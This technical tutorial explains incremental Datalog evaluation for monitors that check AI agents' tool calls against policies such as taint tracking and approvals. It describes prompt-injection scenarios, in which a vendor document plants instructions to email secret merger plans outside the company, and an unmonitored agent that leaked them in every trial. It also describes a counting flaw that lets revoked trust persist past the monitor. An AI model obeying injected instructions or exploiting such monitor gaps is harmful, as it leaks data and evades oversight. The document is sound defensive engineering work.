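# Incremental Datalog evaluation for checking agent runs step by step

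## Datalog rules over an agent's history, and the cost of re-evaluating them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to read files, query databases, run code or send email. Incremental Datalog evaluation can check each call against written rules without going back over the agent's entire history. Datalog is a logical query language from the 1970s. A Datalog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and an evaluator applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. An incremental evaluator keeps its previous results and works out only the consequences of what has changed since. Database researchers developed most of these methods long before language-model agents existed. The methods are useful for agents because an agent's record grows one event at a time, and a checker must decide whether to allow each tool call before it runs.

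### Runs, events and the monitor

A run is one execution of an agent, or of a group of agents working together. It produces a growing record of events: messages, tool calls and tool results. Tool calls can change the world outside the conversation, and some of those changes, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so each call has to be checked before it runs. A monitor is a program outside the agent that holds each call the agent requests (the proposed action) until evaluating the rules produces a verdict, allow or deny.

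Many rules can be checked from the call alone. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on email to outside addresses by reading the recipient field. Other rules depend on earlier events. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may open sensitive medical records only after an authorised supervisor has approved. The monitor then has to check whether an approval exists, who gave it, and whether the request followed from it.

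*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a short proof that a guard cannot make up for missing history by examining the call more carefully. Suppose an agent makes a booking call after the customer has explicitly confirmed, and makes the identical call in another run without any confirmation. The policy permits the first and forbids the second, but a guard that sees only the call must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, the lowest error this guard can achieve exceeds that of a guard with the full history by exactly the average variance of the compliance probability among histories that end in the same call. The excess is zero only if the history makes no difference. The theorem does not guarantee that a guard with the full history will use it well.

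*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, treats the history as a sequence of tool calls. It permits a new call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of some sequence that the policy allows. This is mostly enough for a single agent. With several agents, Palumbo and colleagues argue, a single list obscures which message influenced which action. Their system, FORGE, instead uses an event graph, which has an edge wherever a later event in the run may depend on an earlier one. An action's backward slice is the part of the graph on which it depends, directly or through other events. FORGE's verdict on an action depends on the action and its backward slice.

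### A run of seven events

The FORGE paper illustrates the problem with a run in which no single event looks alarming.

| Event | What happens | Input facts |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | System message with the agent's instructions | none |
| v1 | The user's request | Edge(v0, v1) |
| v2 | Call to read a file | Edge(v1, v2) |
| v3 | The file's contents: a document from an outside vendor | Edge(v2, v3), Untrusted(v3) |
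| v4 | Call to read a second file | Edge(v3, v4) |
| v5 | The second file's contents, which are sensitive | Edge(v4, v5), Sensitive(v5) |
| v6 | Proposed email to an outside address | Edge(v5, v6), ExternalEmail(v6) |

Agents routinely read vendor documents, open sensitive files and email outsiders. Doing all three in one run is risky because an attacker may have planted instructions in the vendor's document (prompt injection), and the email may carry the sensitive file's contents out of the company.

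The six edges simplify the real graph, which is denser because in FORGE a model's message depends on every message in the history that the model received. A chain in which each event depends only on the one before it gives the same verdict and is easier to follow by hand.

### The rules, and how Deny(v6) follows

The right-hand column of the table lists input facts, nine in all, which the monitor supplies. Everything else has to follow by rules. Pared down to essentials, FORGE's rules for this case amount to five lines:

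```
Tainted(x)   :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(y)   :- Edge(x, y), Tainted(x).
HasSecret(x) :- Sensitive(x).
HasSecret(y) :- Edge(x, y), HasSecret(x).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalEmail(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The variables x, y and a stand for any event. Tainted and HasSecret are labels, which are properties of a single event. The second line means that y is tainted if there is an edge from x to y and x is tainted. This rule is recursive because Tainted appears on both sides, so it carries the label along a chain of any length. A derived fact is one that follows from the input facts by the rules.

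The derivation starts with Untrusted(v3), which yields Tainted(v3). The edges from v3 to v4, v4 to v5 and v5 to v6 then yield Tainted(v4), Tainted(v5) and Tainted(v6). Sensitive(v5) yields HasSecret(v5), and the edge from v5 to v6 yields HasSecret(v6). Since v6 is also an external email, Deny(v6) follows, and the monitor blocks it. These steps also explain the denial to a reviewer, because they identify the document and the file responsible. The derivation doesn't use events v0, v1 and v2. The monitor had no grounds to stop the agent earlier, because no rule forbids a tainted read, even though v4 was already tainted when the agent asked for the second file.

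Rules this coarse reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools. Without either policy, the agent completed 83.7% of its ordinary, unattacked tasks. It completed 33.2% under a policy that prohibited consequential calls from any context containing untrusted content and also restricted where confidential data could go. It completed 62.5% under a finer policy that checked where the individual arguments of a call had come from. Both policies kept the attackers' success rate below 1%, so the finer one allowed many more tasks with almost no loss of security, though it requires more detailed queries over the history.

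### Why the evaluation always stops

The evaluator has reached a fixed point when applying the rules yields no new fact. Pure Datalog always reaches one, and Krötzsch's *Modern Datalog* explains why. Rules only add facts, and they cannot introduce new objects as long as every variable to the left of the `:-` also occurs to the right of it. With d objects in the data, a relation with k arguments can therefore hold at most d^k facts. In the seven-event run, Tainted, HasSecret and Deny can each hold at most seven facts, so the evaluator must eventually stop adding them. The order in which it applies the rules does not affect the result. For a fixed set of rules, the work grows at most polynomially with the data.

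Guaranteed termination matters more for a monitor than for most programs because the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a rule language that permits endless loops would turn the enforcement mechanism itself into a denial-of-service risk. Simpler query languages also terminate, but they cannot follow dependencies through chains of arbitrary length. Prolog, which is more general than Datalog, can follow them but is not guaranteed to terminate.

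Policies also need negation. In an earlier version of FORGE, an action was authorised if some rule allowed it and no rule denied it. The evaluator can handle this by computing all the denials before it checks which actions lack one. Other uses of negation can keep evaluation from terminating. Krötzsch gives a pair of rules that make every human underage if not an adult, and an adult if not underage. Starting from one human and no other facts, an evaluator that applies both rules at once concludes that the person is both, then neither, then both again, without end. Stratified negation excludes such programs by sorting the relations into layers and letting a rule negate only relations from a lower layer, which the evaluator has already completed. Evaluation then terminates, but a new input fact can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, if a rule denies an action because it lacks an approval,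 adding the approval removes the denial.

### Naive evaluation, round by round

Naive evaluation is the most direct way to reach the fixed point. In each round, the evaluator applies every rule to all the facts found so far, and it stops after a round that adds no new facts. This takes six rounds on the seven-event run. In the table, a match is one way of satisfying the right-hand side of a rule.

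| Round | Matches | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Tainted(v3), HasSecret(v5) |
| 2 | 4 | Tainted(v4), HasSecret(v6) |
| 3 | 5 | Tainted(v5) |
| 4 | 6 | Tainted(v6) |
| 5 | 7 | Deny(v6) |
| 6 | 7 | none |

The evaluator goes through 31 matches to obtain seven facts. The other 24 matches reproduce facts it already had. For example, it derives Tainted(v3) six times. Krötzsch (2025), in the lecture *Datalog Evaluation*, does the same count for a program that finds all connected pairs in a chain of four edges, and gets 37 matches for ten facts. (The slide says eleven, but five points in a chain have only ten ordered pairs.) The method repeats work because facts never disappear in pure Datalog, so whatever justified a conclusion in one round still justifies it in the next. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Datalog* observes that each round recomputes everything in the round before. *FlowLog*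 (2025), which describes a recent Datalog engine, calls the method wasteful for the same reason.

Semi-naive evaluation removes most of this repetition within a single evaluation by looking in each round only for matches that use a newly derived fact. But a monitor evaluates its rules repeatedly as the run grows. If it discards the results each time, the next evaluation starts from the input facts and derives Tainted(v3) again. This is called full re-evaluation. Incremental evaluation instead stores the derived facts, known as the materialisation, and updates them from the changes to the input facts alone.

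### What a run of 1,000 events costs

To estimate the work of re-evaluating from scratch, suppose that every event depends on all earlier ones, as in a single long conversation where the model rereads everything before each reply. A run of n events then has n(n−1)/2 edges, or 499,500 for 1,000 events. Suppose also that one evaluation visits each edge exactly once. This understates the work of full re-evaluation, since naive evaluation goes over the edges again in every round.

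Full re-evaluation after the k-th event visits the k(k−1)/2 edges that exist by then. Summed over the whole run, that comes to

(n+1) · n · (n−1) / 6 = 1,001 × 1,000 × 999 / 6 = 166,666,500

or about 167 million visits. An incremental evaluator that handles each new edge once, when it arrives, makes 499,500. The ratio is (n+1)/3, here about 334, and it keeps growing with the length of the run. A monitor that evaluates only before tool calls, say at every second event, halves the larger figure to about 83 million, which changes little.

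| Events in the run | Edges, and total visits if updating | Total visits if starting over | Last check, updating | Last check, starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 56 | 6 | 21 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 166,650 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,666,500 | 999 | 499,500 |

Assuming one visit per edge works for rules that pass a label from event to event, but not for rules that compute the transitive closure, which is the set of all pairs of events joined by a chain of dependencies. The usual recursive rule for transitive closure extends each known pair by one more edge. On the dense graph of 1,000 events, that rule has about 166 million matches in a single evaluation, and none adds a new pair because an edge already joins each pair directly. A poorly written policy can therefore waste as much work as the choice of evaluator saves.

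Runs of 1,000 events occur but are far from typical. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub and found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. If each call and its result count as two events, and we add some messages, the average session has about 100 events. Starting over after every event then takes 166,650 visits in total, which is trivial for a computer. Harder tasks produce longer runs. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through both the screen and the command line, the best attempts used a median of 76 tool calls and a maximum of 471, or more than 900 events. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), on coding sessions with a simulated user, reports one session in which the agent took over 1,000 steps.

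The longest runs are the least likely to have fully dense graphs. *QwenGyre* (2026) examines a run in which the coding agent Claude Code built a software library and produced 1,347 distinct messages. If each message had depended on all earlier ones, the graph would have had 906,531 edges. But the main agent delegated work to sub-agents with separate contexts, so many of the messages never appeared together in one context. The figures for dense graphs are therefore upper limits on the number of edges.

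*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that most policies do not require the monitor to re-examine the full path of a run at each step. A small running summary, updated in constant time, is enough for every policy in the paper's catalogue and, it claims, for the large majority of practical ones. The seven-event example seems to support this. In a single conversation where each event depends on all earlier ones, Tainted and HasSecret reduce to two yes-or-no flags, which can replace 499,500 edges. One flag records whether anything untrusted has come in yet, and the other records whether anything sensitive has.

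Flags for the whole run are not enough when the run has several contexts. If one agent reads the vendor's document and a second agent, which has had no contact with the first, reads the sensitive file and writes the email, these flags would block a harmless message. Separate flags for each agent would need updating whenever agents exchange messages, which amounts to tracking the dependency graph. Approvals raise a similar difficulty. In one of FORGE's case studies, five specialised agents query a database of drug labels, and a supervisor's approval counts only for the agent session that obtained it. Maintaining a running summary is also a form of incremental evaluation, but the update code has to be written by hand for each policy. An incremental Datalog engine works out the updates from the rules, so a new policy requires new rules but no new update code.

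Whatever does the updating, the total work over a run is a separate matter from the delay before one action. At an assumed ten million edge visits per second, starting over at each of 1,000 events takes about 17 seconds of computing in total, but no action waits more than a twentieth of a second, the time for the last and largest evaluation. With updating, the last check takes a tenth of a millisecond. An operator who monitors thousands of runs pays for all the computing, while a person waiting for one agent notices only the delay, and a twentieth of a second is easy to miss next to the seconds that a language model takes to write a message. An evaluator that is quick at 999 events can still be slow at the one where a new fact overturns many earlier conclusions, so a small total does not guarantee short delays. Work that the evaluator finishes while the model is still composing its next message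 does not delay any action.

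## Semi-naive evaluation: deriving only what is new

Semi-naive evaluation can skip every match made up entirely of older facts, because the evaluator has already drawn the conclusion from them. To do so, it keeps the new facts from the last round, called the delta, separate from the rest. In *Rule Ordering in Bottom-Up Fixpoint Evaluation of Logic Programs*, Ramakrishnan, Srivastava and Sudarshan use the term "semi-naive property" for the resulting guarantee that an evaluator never repeats an inference.

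### The loop

The evaluator works with three sets of derived facts. In the pseudocode below, `old` holds the facts derived before the last round, `delta` holds the facts the last round added, and `current` is their union.

```
old   := {}
delta := conclusions of the rules that use input facts only
while delta is not empty:
    current := old + delta
    new     := conclusions of the delta rules, from delta, old and current
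    old     := current
    delta   := new - current
```

A delta rule is an ordinary rule rewritten so that one of its facts must come from the delta. The last line removes conclusions the evaluator already had. When no new conclusions remain, `old` contains the fixed point. *The Choice Construct in the Souffle Language* (2021), on the Datalog engine that FORGE uses, describes the same loop with two auxiliary relations for each recursive relation, one for the current round's facts and one for the previous round's.

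On the seven-event run, the loop goes like this:

| Round | Delta at the start | Matches | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (input facts only) | 2 | Tainted(v3), HasSecret(v5) |
| 2 | Tainted(v3), HasSecret(v5) | 2 | Tainted(v4), HasSecret(v6) |
| 3 | Tainted(v4), HasSecret(v6) | 1 | Tainted(v5) |
| 4 | Tainted(v5) | 1 | Tainted(v6) |
| 5 | Tainted(v6) | 1 | Deny(v6) |
| 6 | Deny(v6) | 0 | none |

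The evaluator makes seven matches for seven facts, compared with 31 for naive evaluation. It still takes six rounds, because a label moves only one edge per round. An engine that works layer by layer, a common practice according to *FlowLog*, would complete both labels before applying the Deny rule.

Semi-naive evaluation needs more bookkeeping than naive evaluation. In *A Differential Datalog Interpreter*, Stephenson (2023) lists separate delta relations, several indexes and fast set operations, and warns that a careless implementation can lose more on these than it gains. The indexes matter most for a monitor. Given Tainted(v5), the evaluator must find the edges that leave v5 without reading all the others. If it scans the whole edge list for every fact in the delta, the work again grows with the length of the run, however small the delta is.

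### Delta rules for one recursive atom and for two

An atom is a single condition in a rule, such as Edge(x, y) or Tainted(x). The rule that carries taint along an edge has two atoms, but only Tainted can grow during an evaluation, since the edges are input facts. At the start of a round, every Tainted fact is either old or in the delta. The rule's matches therefore fall into two groups: an edge with an old fact, or an edge with a delta fact. The evaluator went through all the matches with old facts in the previous round, which leaves one delta rule:

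```
Tainted(y) :- Edge(x, y), ΔTainted(x).
```

Rules with at most one recursive atom are called linear, and they take less work to evaluate because each needs only one delta rule. The usual rule for transitive closure, which extends a known pair by one edge, is linear, and *Fixing Incremental Computation* (2018) gives its delta rule in the same form.

Transitive closure also has a version that joins two known pairs:

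```
T(x, z) :- T(x, y), T(y, z).
```

Now both atoms can grow. Writing T as old + Δ in both places and multiplying out, as one would for a square, gives four kinds of match: old with old, Δ with old, old with Δ, and Δ with Δ. Only the matches of old with old are already done. Two delta rules cover the rest:

```
T(x, z) :- ΔT(x, y), T_current(y, z).
T(x, z) :- T_old(x, y), ΔT(y, z).
```

T_current includes Δ, so the upper rule matches Δ with both T_old and Δ itself. The lower rule must use T_old, or it would find every match of Δ with Δ a second time.

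Krötzsch (2018), in *Database Theory*, uses the chain 1→2→3→4→5 to show why an evaluator cannot join the delta only with itself. After the second round, the delta contains T(1,3), T(2,4) and T(3,5). No two of these facts join to produce T(1,4). The evaluator must join one of them with a fact from the first round, either T(1,3) with T(3,4) or T(1,2) with T(2,4).

The amount of work depends on which rule and which versions are used. On this chain, Krötzsch counts 37 matches for naive evaluation of the pair-joining rule, and the semi-naive version reduces this to 14. The other three figures were counted by hand in the same way.

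| How the evaluator obtains the ten pairs | Matches |
|---|---|
| Joining two pairs, naive | 37 |
| Joining two pairs, semi-naive, T_current in both delta rules | 18 |
| Joining two pairs, semi-naive, T_old in one of them | 14 |
| Extending a pair by one edge, naive | 40 |
| Extending a pair by one edge, semi-naive | 10 |

Even the careful version makes 14 matches for ten facts, because T(1,5) follows in three ways, from a split at 2, 3 or 4. Semi-naive evaluation never repeats a match, but it can reach the same fact through different matches. The linear rule avoids this on a chain, since each pair has only one first edge, but it needs more rounds. On a chain of 10,000 events, it would need about 10,000 rounds and 50 million matches. Joining pairs doubles the length of the known chains each round, so it would finish in about 16 rounds, but it would take about 167 billion matches.

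The same construction turns a rule with m atoms that can grow into m delta rules, each with the delta in a different place. *Better Together* (2023), which combines Datalog with a method for reasoning about equal expressions, uses the simpler form without old versions and proves that its semi-naive evaluation produces the same database as naive evaluation. The old versions therefore prevent duplicate matches but are not needed for a correct result.

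The idea goes back to Bancilhon's *Naive Evaluation of Recursively Defined Relations*, a 1985 workshop paper that became a book chapter in 1986. Bancilhon treats a recursive query as an equation R = f(R), where f is monotone, meaning that a larger R never gives a smaller result. When R grows by dR, f(R) grows by f(R + dR) − f(R). The paper gives rules for computing this difference for joins, unions, selections and the other standard database operations, and uses it to avoid the duplicate work of the naive method. Balbin and Ramamohanarao (1987) extended the approach in *A Generalization of the Differential Approach to Recursive Query Evaluation*.

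### From one step of a run to the next

Within a single evaluation the input facts stay the same, so a delta rule for Edge would have nothing to work on. Between two steps of a run they do change, because each event brings new edges. The evaluator can then keep its materialisation, put the new input facts into the delta and run the same loop, provided that it also has delta rules for the input relations. The taint rule now has two atoms that can grow, and so it gets two delta rules:

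```
Tainted(y) :- ΔEdge(x, y), Tainted_current(x).
Tainted(y) :- Edge_old(x, y), ΔTainted(x).
```

This gives the right answer because the materialisation was a fixed point before the new event arrived, so the conclusion of any match that uses only earlier facts is already stored. *An Evaluation Algorithm for Datalog with Equality* (2023) recommends semi-naive evaluation for online use because, as long as users only add data between evaluations, the first round of the next evaluation needs to consider only matches that involve the added data.

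Stephenson describes a coarser way to continue, in which the evaluator treats all previously derived facts as the first delta. This is also correct, and it avoids the need for delta rules for the input relations. But the first round then goes over the entire materialisation, so a monitor that adds one event at a time loses most of the benefit.

Suppose the monitor has processed v0 to v5 and the agent now asks to send the email, v6. The materialisation contains Tainted(v3), Tainted(v4), Tainted(v5) and HasSecret(v5). Two input facts arrive, Edge(v5, v6) and ExternalEmail(v6).

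| Round | Delta at the start | Matches | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge(v5, v6), ExternalEmail(v6) | 2 | Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) |
| 2 | Tainted(v6), HasSecret(v6) | 1 | Deny(v6) |
| 3 | Deny(v6) | 0 | none |

In the first round, the evaluator matches the new edge with the two labels stored for v5 and derives both labels for v6. It cannot match ExternalEmail(v6) with any labels yet, because v6 has none when the round begins. In the second round, it combines ExternalEmail(v6) with both labels to derive Deny(v6). The evaluator makes three matches, looks up the labels of v5 and does not revisit any earlier event. Starting over would have taken seven matches, even with semi-naive evaluation.

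FORGE's actual graph is denser, so v6 would have more incoming edges. With an edge from each of the six earlier events, the evaluator would derive Tainted(v6) three times, from v3, v4 and v5, and the total would rise to five matches. The work grows with the number of edges into the new event and does not depend on the edges among the earlier events. The estimate of 499,500 visits for a dense run of 1,000 events was based on an evaluator of this kind.

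### Why event graphs suit this method

In many graphs, adding one edge can produce many new facts. An edge from the end of one 5,000-node chain to the start of another adds 25 million pairs to the transitive closure, and a label at the start of the first chain may have to propagate through all 5,000 nodes of the second.

An event graph doesn't normally grow in this way. A new event has edges only from earlier events, and nothing depends on it yet. Tainted and HasSecret propagate forward along edges, so the new event cannot change the labels of earlier events. The evaluator reads the labels of the new event's direct predecessors, computes the new event's own labels, and does not need to revisit it. User messages also fit this pattern, because FORGE records each one as depending on the latest message the user could see. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Policy Enforcement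 for Agentic Systems*, the current version of the FORGE paper, that the graph only grows within a session and so suits incremental evaluation. They list this as future work, so FORGE does not yet do it.

Information about old events can arrive late. For example, a scanner may take a while to classify the vendor's document and report Untrusted(v3) only after v5 has entered the graph. The fact goes into the delta like any other, and Tainted(v3), Tainted(v4) and Tainted(v5) follow in successive rounds. The labels are correct, but this time the evaluator has to revisit earlier events. A late edge has the same effect. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a function FORGE observes may start its own concurrent tasks, whose messages reach the graph too late for a check that should have taken them into account. The evaluator can correct the labels afterwards, but by then the monitor may have released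 an email that can't be recalled.

### Two labels or fifty million pairs

How much an evaluator has to store and update depends heavily on how the author writes the policy. The February 2026 version of the FORGE paper, *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, builds a recursive relation called Depends, which links each event to everything in its backward slice. The current version still uses Depends in one of its policies against data theft. In outline, with Depends(y, x) meaning that y depends on x, the taint part looks like this:

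```
Depends(y, x) :- Edge(x, y).
Depends(z, x) :- Edge(y, z), Depends(y, x).
Tainted(x)    :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(y)    :- Depends(y, x), Tainted(x).
```

Palumbo and colleagues tested the policy on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, using a document that contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. Over five trials, the monitor blocked all six attempts to send the email, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. With no monitor and only a prompt forbidding such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

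Depends computes more than the verdict requires, though. The relation already covers chains of every length, and then the last line recurses over it again. An author can drop Depends and carry taint over direct edges, as the five-line policy for the seven-event run does. Both versions mark exactly the same events. If an untrusted event u influences y, a chain of edges leads from u to y, and the direct-edge rule passes the label along it one event at a time. Conversely, the rule only moves a label along existing edges, so every tainted event has a chain leading back to an untrusted one.

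The transitive closure of a chain of n events has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 49,995,000 for 10,000 events, whereas tracking two labels over the same events produces at most 20,000 label facts. The table compares a chain with a fully dense graph of the same length. The last row assumes that the first event carries both labels and passes them to all the others.

| 10,000 events | Chain | Dense graph |
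|---|---|---|
| Direct edges | 9,999 | 49,995,000 |
| Pairs in Depends | 49,995,000 | 49,995,000 |
| Facts for two labels, at most | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Matches to derive Depends | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion |
| Matches to derive both labels | 20,000 | about 100 million |

If an event number takes four bytes, the pairs take up about 400 megabytes without an index, and the labels take up 80 kilobytes. FORGE's policy engine is a pool of workers that each hold a copy of the graph in memory. If eight workers each stored the closure too, the eight copies would take up 3.2 gigabytes for a single run.

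On a chain, the delay before an action is short even with Depends. The 10,000th event adds 9,999 pairs, which takes about a millisecond at ten million matches per second. On the dense graph, the same rule goes through the backward slice of each of the 9,999 predecessors, which takes some 50 million matches, or five seconds, for one event. The two labels need about 20,000 matches there, or two milliseconds.

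The dense graph also limits how much memory labels can save, because it has as many direct edges as pairs. Once an event's labels are settled, the label rules no longer need the edges into it. A monitor could discard those edges if it were guaranteed that no late facts would arrive and no other rule would need them. None of this matters much for ordinary runs, because at 100 events, roughly the average for a coding session, Depends has at most 4,950 pairs.

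Fully re-evaluating the closure takes even more work if the evaluator is naive. *Change actions* (2020) points out that, with n edges, the last round of naive evaluation can derive on the order of n² facts that it already has. On the 10,000-event chain, the evaluator would go through all 50 million pairs again only to find that nothing is missing.

The direction of the recursion matters as well when events arrive one by one. The rule above joins the new edge to the stored slice of the event before it, and obtains all 9,999 new pairs in the first round. An equally correct version extends the chain at its far end:

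```
Depends(z, x) :- Edge(x, y), Depends(z, y).
```

With this version, the evaluator starts from the new event and walks back one edge per round, so on the chain it takes about 10,000 rounds to find the same pairs.

### Policies that need pairs

A label records that some untrusted source influenced an event, but not which one. That is enough unless the source and the proposed action have to match in some respect.

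One example is FORGE's rule for the drug-label database, where an approval counts for only one agent session. A new session begins each time another agent delegates a query to the database agent. An ordinary label, HasApproval, would spread along every edge, including those from an approved session back to the delegating agent and into the next session, so the next query would pass without its own approval. FORGE's policy instead uses DependsSameAgent, a relation between two events, to connect the query to an approval in the same session. Over 15 trials, the monitor blocked 40 queries that lacked such an approval. Each time, the agent obtained the approval and tried again, and all 15 final answers were correct.

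Such a policy needs pairs, but it doesn't need all of them. The evaluator can carry the identity of the approval along with the label:

```
HasApproval(p, p) :- Approval(p).
HasApproval(y, p) :- Edge(x, y), HasApproval(x, p).
```

The monitor then checks whether p and the proposed action belong to the same session. With 10,000 events and 40 approvals, this relation has at most 400,000 facts, compared with 50 million in the full closure. If the policy requires the whole chain from approval to query to stay within one session, the monitor can get the same answer without this relation by passing a plain label only along edges inside a session.

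Customer-service rules often have the same structure. In FORGE's retail policy, an agent may change an order only after looking up that order, so a label meaning "has looked up an order" would let it change one it hadn't looked up. Explanations raise a milder version of the problem. A reviewer may want to know which document tainted an email, but the monitor can find it by walking back from the one denied action, without storing sources for every event.

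A policy for coding agents turns the direction around. In FORGE's test with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot Chat, the agent may publish its code only if a passing security scan followed every edit. A scan covers an edit only if the edit lies in the scan's backward slice, so a scan run before the edit does not count. The FORGE paper writes this condition over pairs of scans and edits. In a single conversation one label is enough, provided that it travels backward:

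```
Covered(s) :- PassedScan(s).
Covered(x) :- Edge(x, y), Covered(y).
```

When a scan passes, the evaluator spreads the label to all the events the scan depends on, stopping at any event that already has it. Over a whole run, it still follows each edge at most once. But a new event can now change the labels of old ones, so an edit's labels are no longer final when the edit arrives. With several agents, the policy must also check that the request to publish depends on the scan, because one agent's request might not depend on a scan that another agent ran. A single label cannot record whether it does.

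### Where adding facts is not enough

Semi-naive evaluation fails on the scan policy, which denies publication if any edit is not covered. Suppose the agent edits a file and tries to publish. The evaluator derives Uncovered for the edit, and the monitor blocks the request. The agent runs the scan, which passes, and tries again. The scan only added input facts, yet Uncovered is now false. Semi-naive evaluation adds Covered but leaves Uncovered in the materialisation, so the monitor would block the second request and every later one.

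The method has this limit because Bancilhon assumes that f is monotone. Negation and totals break that assumption. For example, FORGE's test policy also stops further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes have gone unscanned, and that total has to fall after a passing scan. A monitor can handle both cases by updating the lower layers incrementally and recomputing everything above a negation or a total for each proposed action. This takes little computation if the upper layers are small.

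Corrections to the input facts are harder to contain because they also affect the lower layers. If a reviewer clears the vendor's document, Untrusted(v3) must be removed. Tainted(v3) through Tainted(v6) and Deny(v6) should also be removed, unless another untrusted source influenced those events. Semi-naive evaluation stores each fact once and does not record how many derivations support it, so it cannot determine which of these facts to remove.

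## Withdrawing conclusions: counting and delete-and-rederive

An event graph only grows, but some of the facts a monitor relies on can stop being true. Palumbo and colleagues sort a policy's input facts into facts about events, facts about dependencies between events, and domain facts, such as file classifications, user roles and approvals. Domain facts can change during a run. A supervisor may revoke an approval, an administrator may remove a user's role, or a reviewer may decide that a vendor's document is trustworthy after all. An engine that keeps only a recent window of the run also withdraws facts as they expire.

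Some facts change at every check. FORGE's policy against data theft contains the condition Current(id), which identifies the event that issued the proposed action. An incremental evaluator that stored Current(id) as a fact would have to replace it before each verdict.

A developer might hope to avoid withdrawals by recording each revocation as one more event. The record then only grows, and a rule takes the revocation into account:

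```
Approved(r) :- Approval(e, r), not Revoked(e).
```

This still leaves conclusions to withdraw. When Revoked(e) arrives, Approved(r) stops being true, and the evaluator has to remove it and every conclusion that depends on it.

People can directly withdraw only input facts. A reviewer who thinks the email in the seven-event run is harmless cannot delete Deny(v6), because the rules would derive it again. Withdrawing either Untrusted(v3) or Sensitive(v5) would remove the denial, but the rules don't determine which one to withdraw. Motik, Nenov and colleagues point out in *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* that updates to derived facts are ambiguous, and that practical systems therefore usually accept changes only to input facts. The correct result is then whatever full re-evaluation would produce from the changed input.

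### An approval that removes a denial

One of FORGE's example rules denies a protected call when no approval is present. For an agent that opens medical records, the policy might look like this:

```
HasApproval(a) :- Opens(a, r), Approves(p, r), Supervisor(p).
Deny(a)        :- Opens(a, r), not HasApproval(a).
```

Suppose call a is a request to open record r, which nobody has approved. The evaluator derives Deny(a), and the monitor holds the call while a supervisor, Ada, decides whether to approve r. She approves it, which adds the fact Approves(ada, r), and the evaluator must then remove Deny(a).

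The evaluator updates the layers of stratified negation from the bottom up, passing the net changes in each layer to the one above. Under a "not", a fact added below cancels the matches that relied on its absence, and a fact removed below makes new matches possible. Here, the new input fact yields HasApproval(a) in the lower layer, which cancels the match that supported Deny(a), so the monitor can release the call. If the evaluator had updated Deny first, it would have found no change in HasApproval and left the denial in place.

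For the same reason, the evaluator cannot process all the deletions in an update and then all the additions. Motik and colleagues give an example in which adding one input fact creates three derived facts and removes two others. Another derived fact loses a derivation but stays because it has others. Within each layer, the evaluator must distinguish facts that have lost only some of their derivations from those that have lost all of them.

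### Counting the support for each fact

The simplest way to withdraw conclusions is to store with each derived fact the number of matches that currently produce it. The evaluator raises this count when a new match appears, lowers it when a match stops holding, and removes the fact when the count reaches zero. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presented this counting algorithm for rules without recursion, including rules with negation and totals.

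The table follows call a through several changes of mind. Ben is a second supervisor.

| Change to the input | Count of HasApproval(a) | Count of Deny(a) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to open the record | 0 | 1 |
| Ada approves | 1 | 0 |
| Ben approves | 2 | 0 |
| Ben stops being a supervisor | 1 | 0 |
| Ada revokes her approval | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator passes a change to dependent rules only when a count leaves zero or returns to it. When Ben approves and later loses his role, the evaluator adjusts one count each time and doesn't re-evaluate Deny.

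According to Gupta and colleagues, keeping the counts costs little or nothing beyond deriving the facts, and the algorithm computes exactly the facts that appear or disappear. It can still do some unnecessary work on the way. Suppose Ben's approval arrives in the same update that ends his role. The 1993 method matches the new approval with the old role, which adds one to the count, then matches it with the removed role, which subtracts one. The result is correct, but the approval and the role never held at the same time. Motik and colleagues found this inefficiency and designed a version that considers only matches valid before or after the update. (Differential dataflow also works with signed differences of this kind.)

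A system could instead store every derivation in full, as the truth maintenance systems of early artificial intelligence research did. A reviewer could then see at once why a fact holds, but the system would need far more memory. For the two labels in the dense run of 10,000 events, it would store about 100 million matches instead of 20,000 counts.

Counting also means that a monitor that must handle withdrawals has to keep edges even after the labels have settled. The evaluator needs the edges that lead to later events to lower those events' counts.

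### Two people who vouch for each other

Counting can go wrong when a fact helps to support itself. Consider a policy under which a principal, meaning a person or agent whose identity the monitor can check, is trusted if an administrator has appointed them or if another trusted principal vouches for them:

```
Trusted(p) :- Appointed(p).
Trusted(q) :- Vouches(p, q), Trusted(p).
```

An administrator has appointed Ada, and Ada and Ben vouch for each other. Trusted(ada) has a count of two, one from the appointment and one from Ben. Trusted(ben) has a count of one, from Ada. When the administrator withdraws Ada's appointment, her count falls to one, which is not zero, so the evaluator keeps Trusted(ada) and stops. Both remain trusted, although nothing outside the pair supports either of them. Full re-evaluation would derive neither fact. Motik and colleagues compare the problem to reference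 counting in programming languages, which cannot free two objects that point to each other.

This error is dangerous for a monitor because it would allow an action that relies on Ada's authority after she had lost it. A Tainted label that remained after its support was gone would only make the monitor block actions it should allow.

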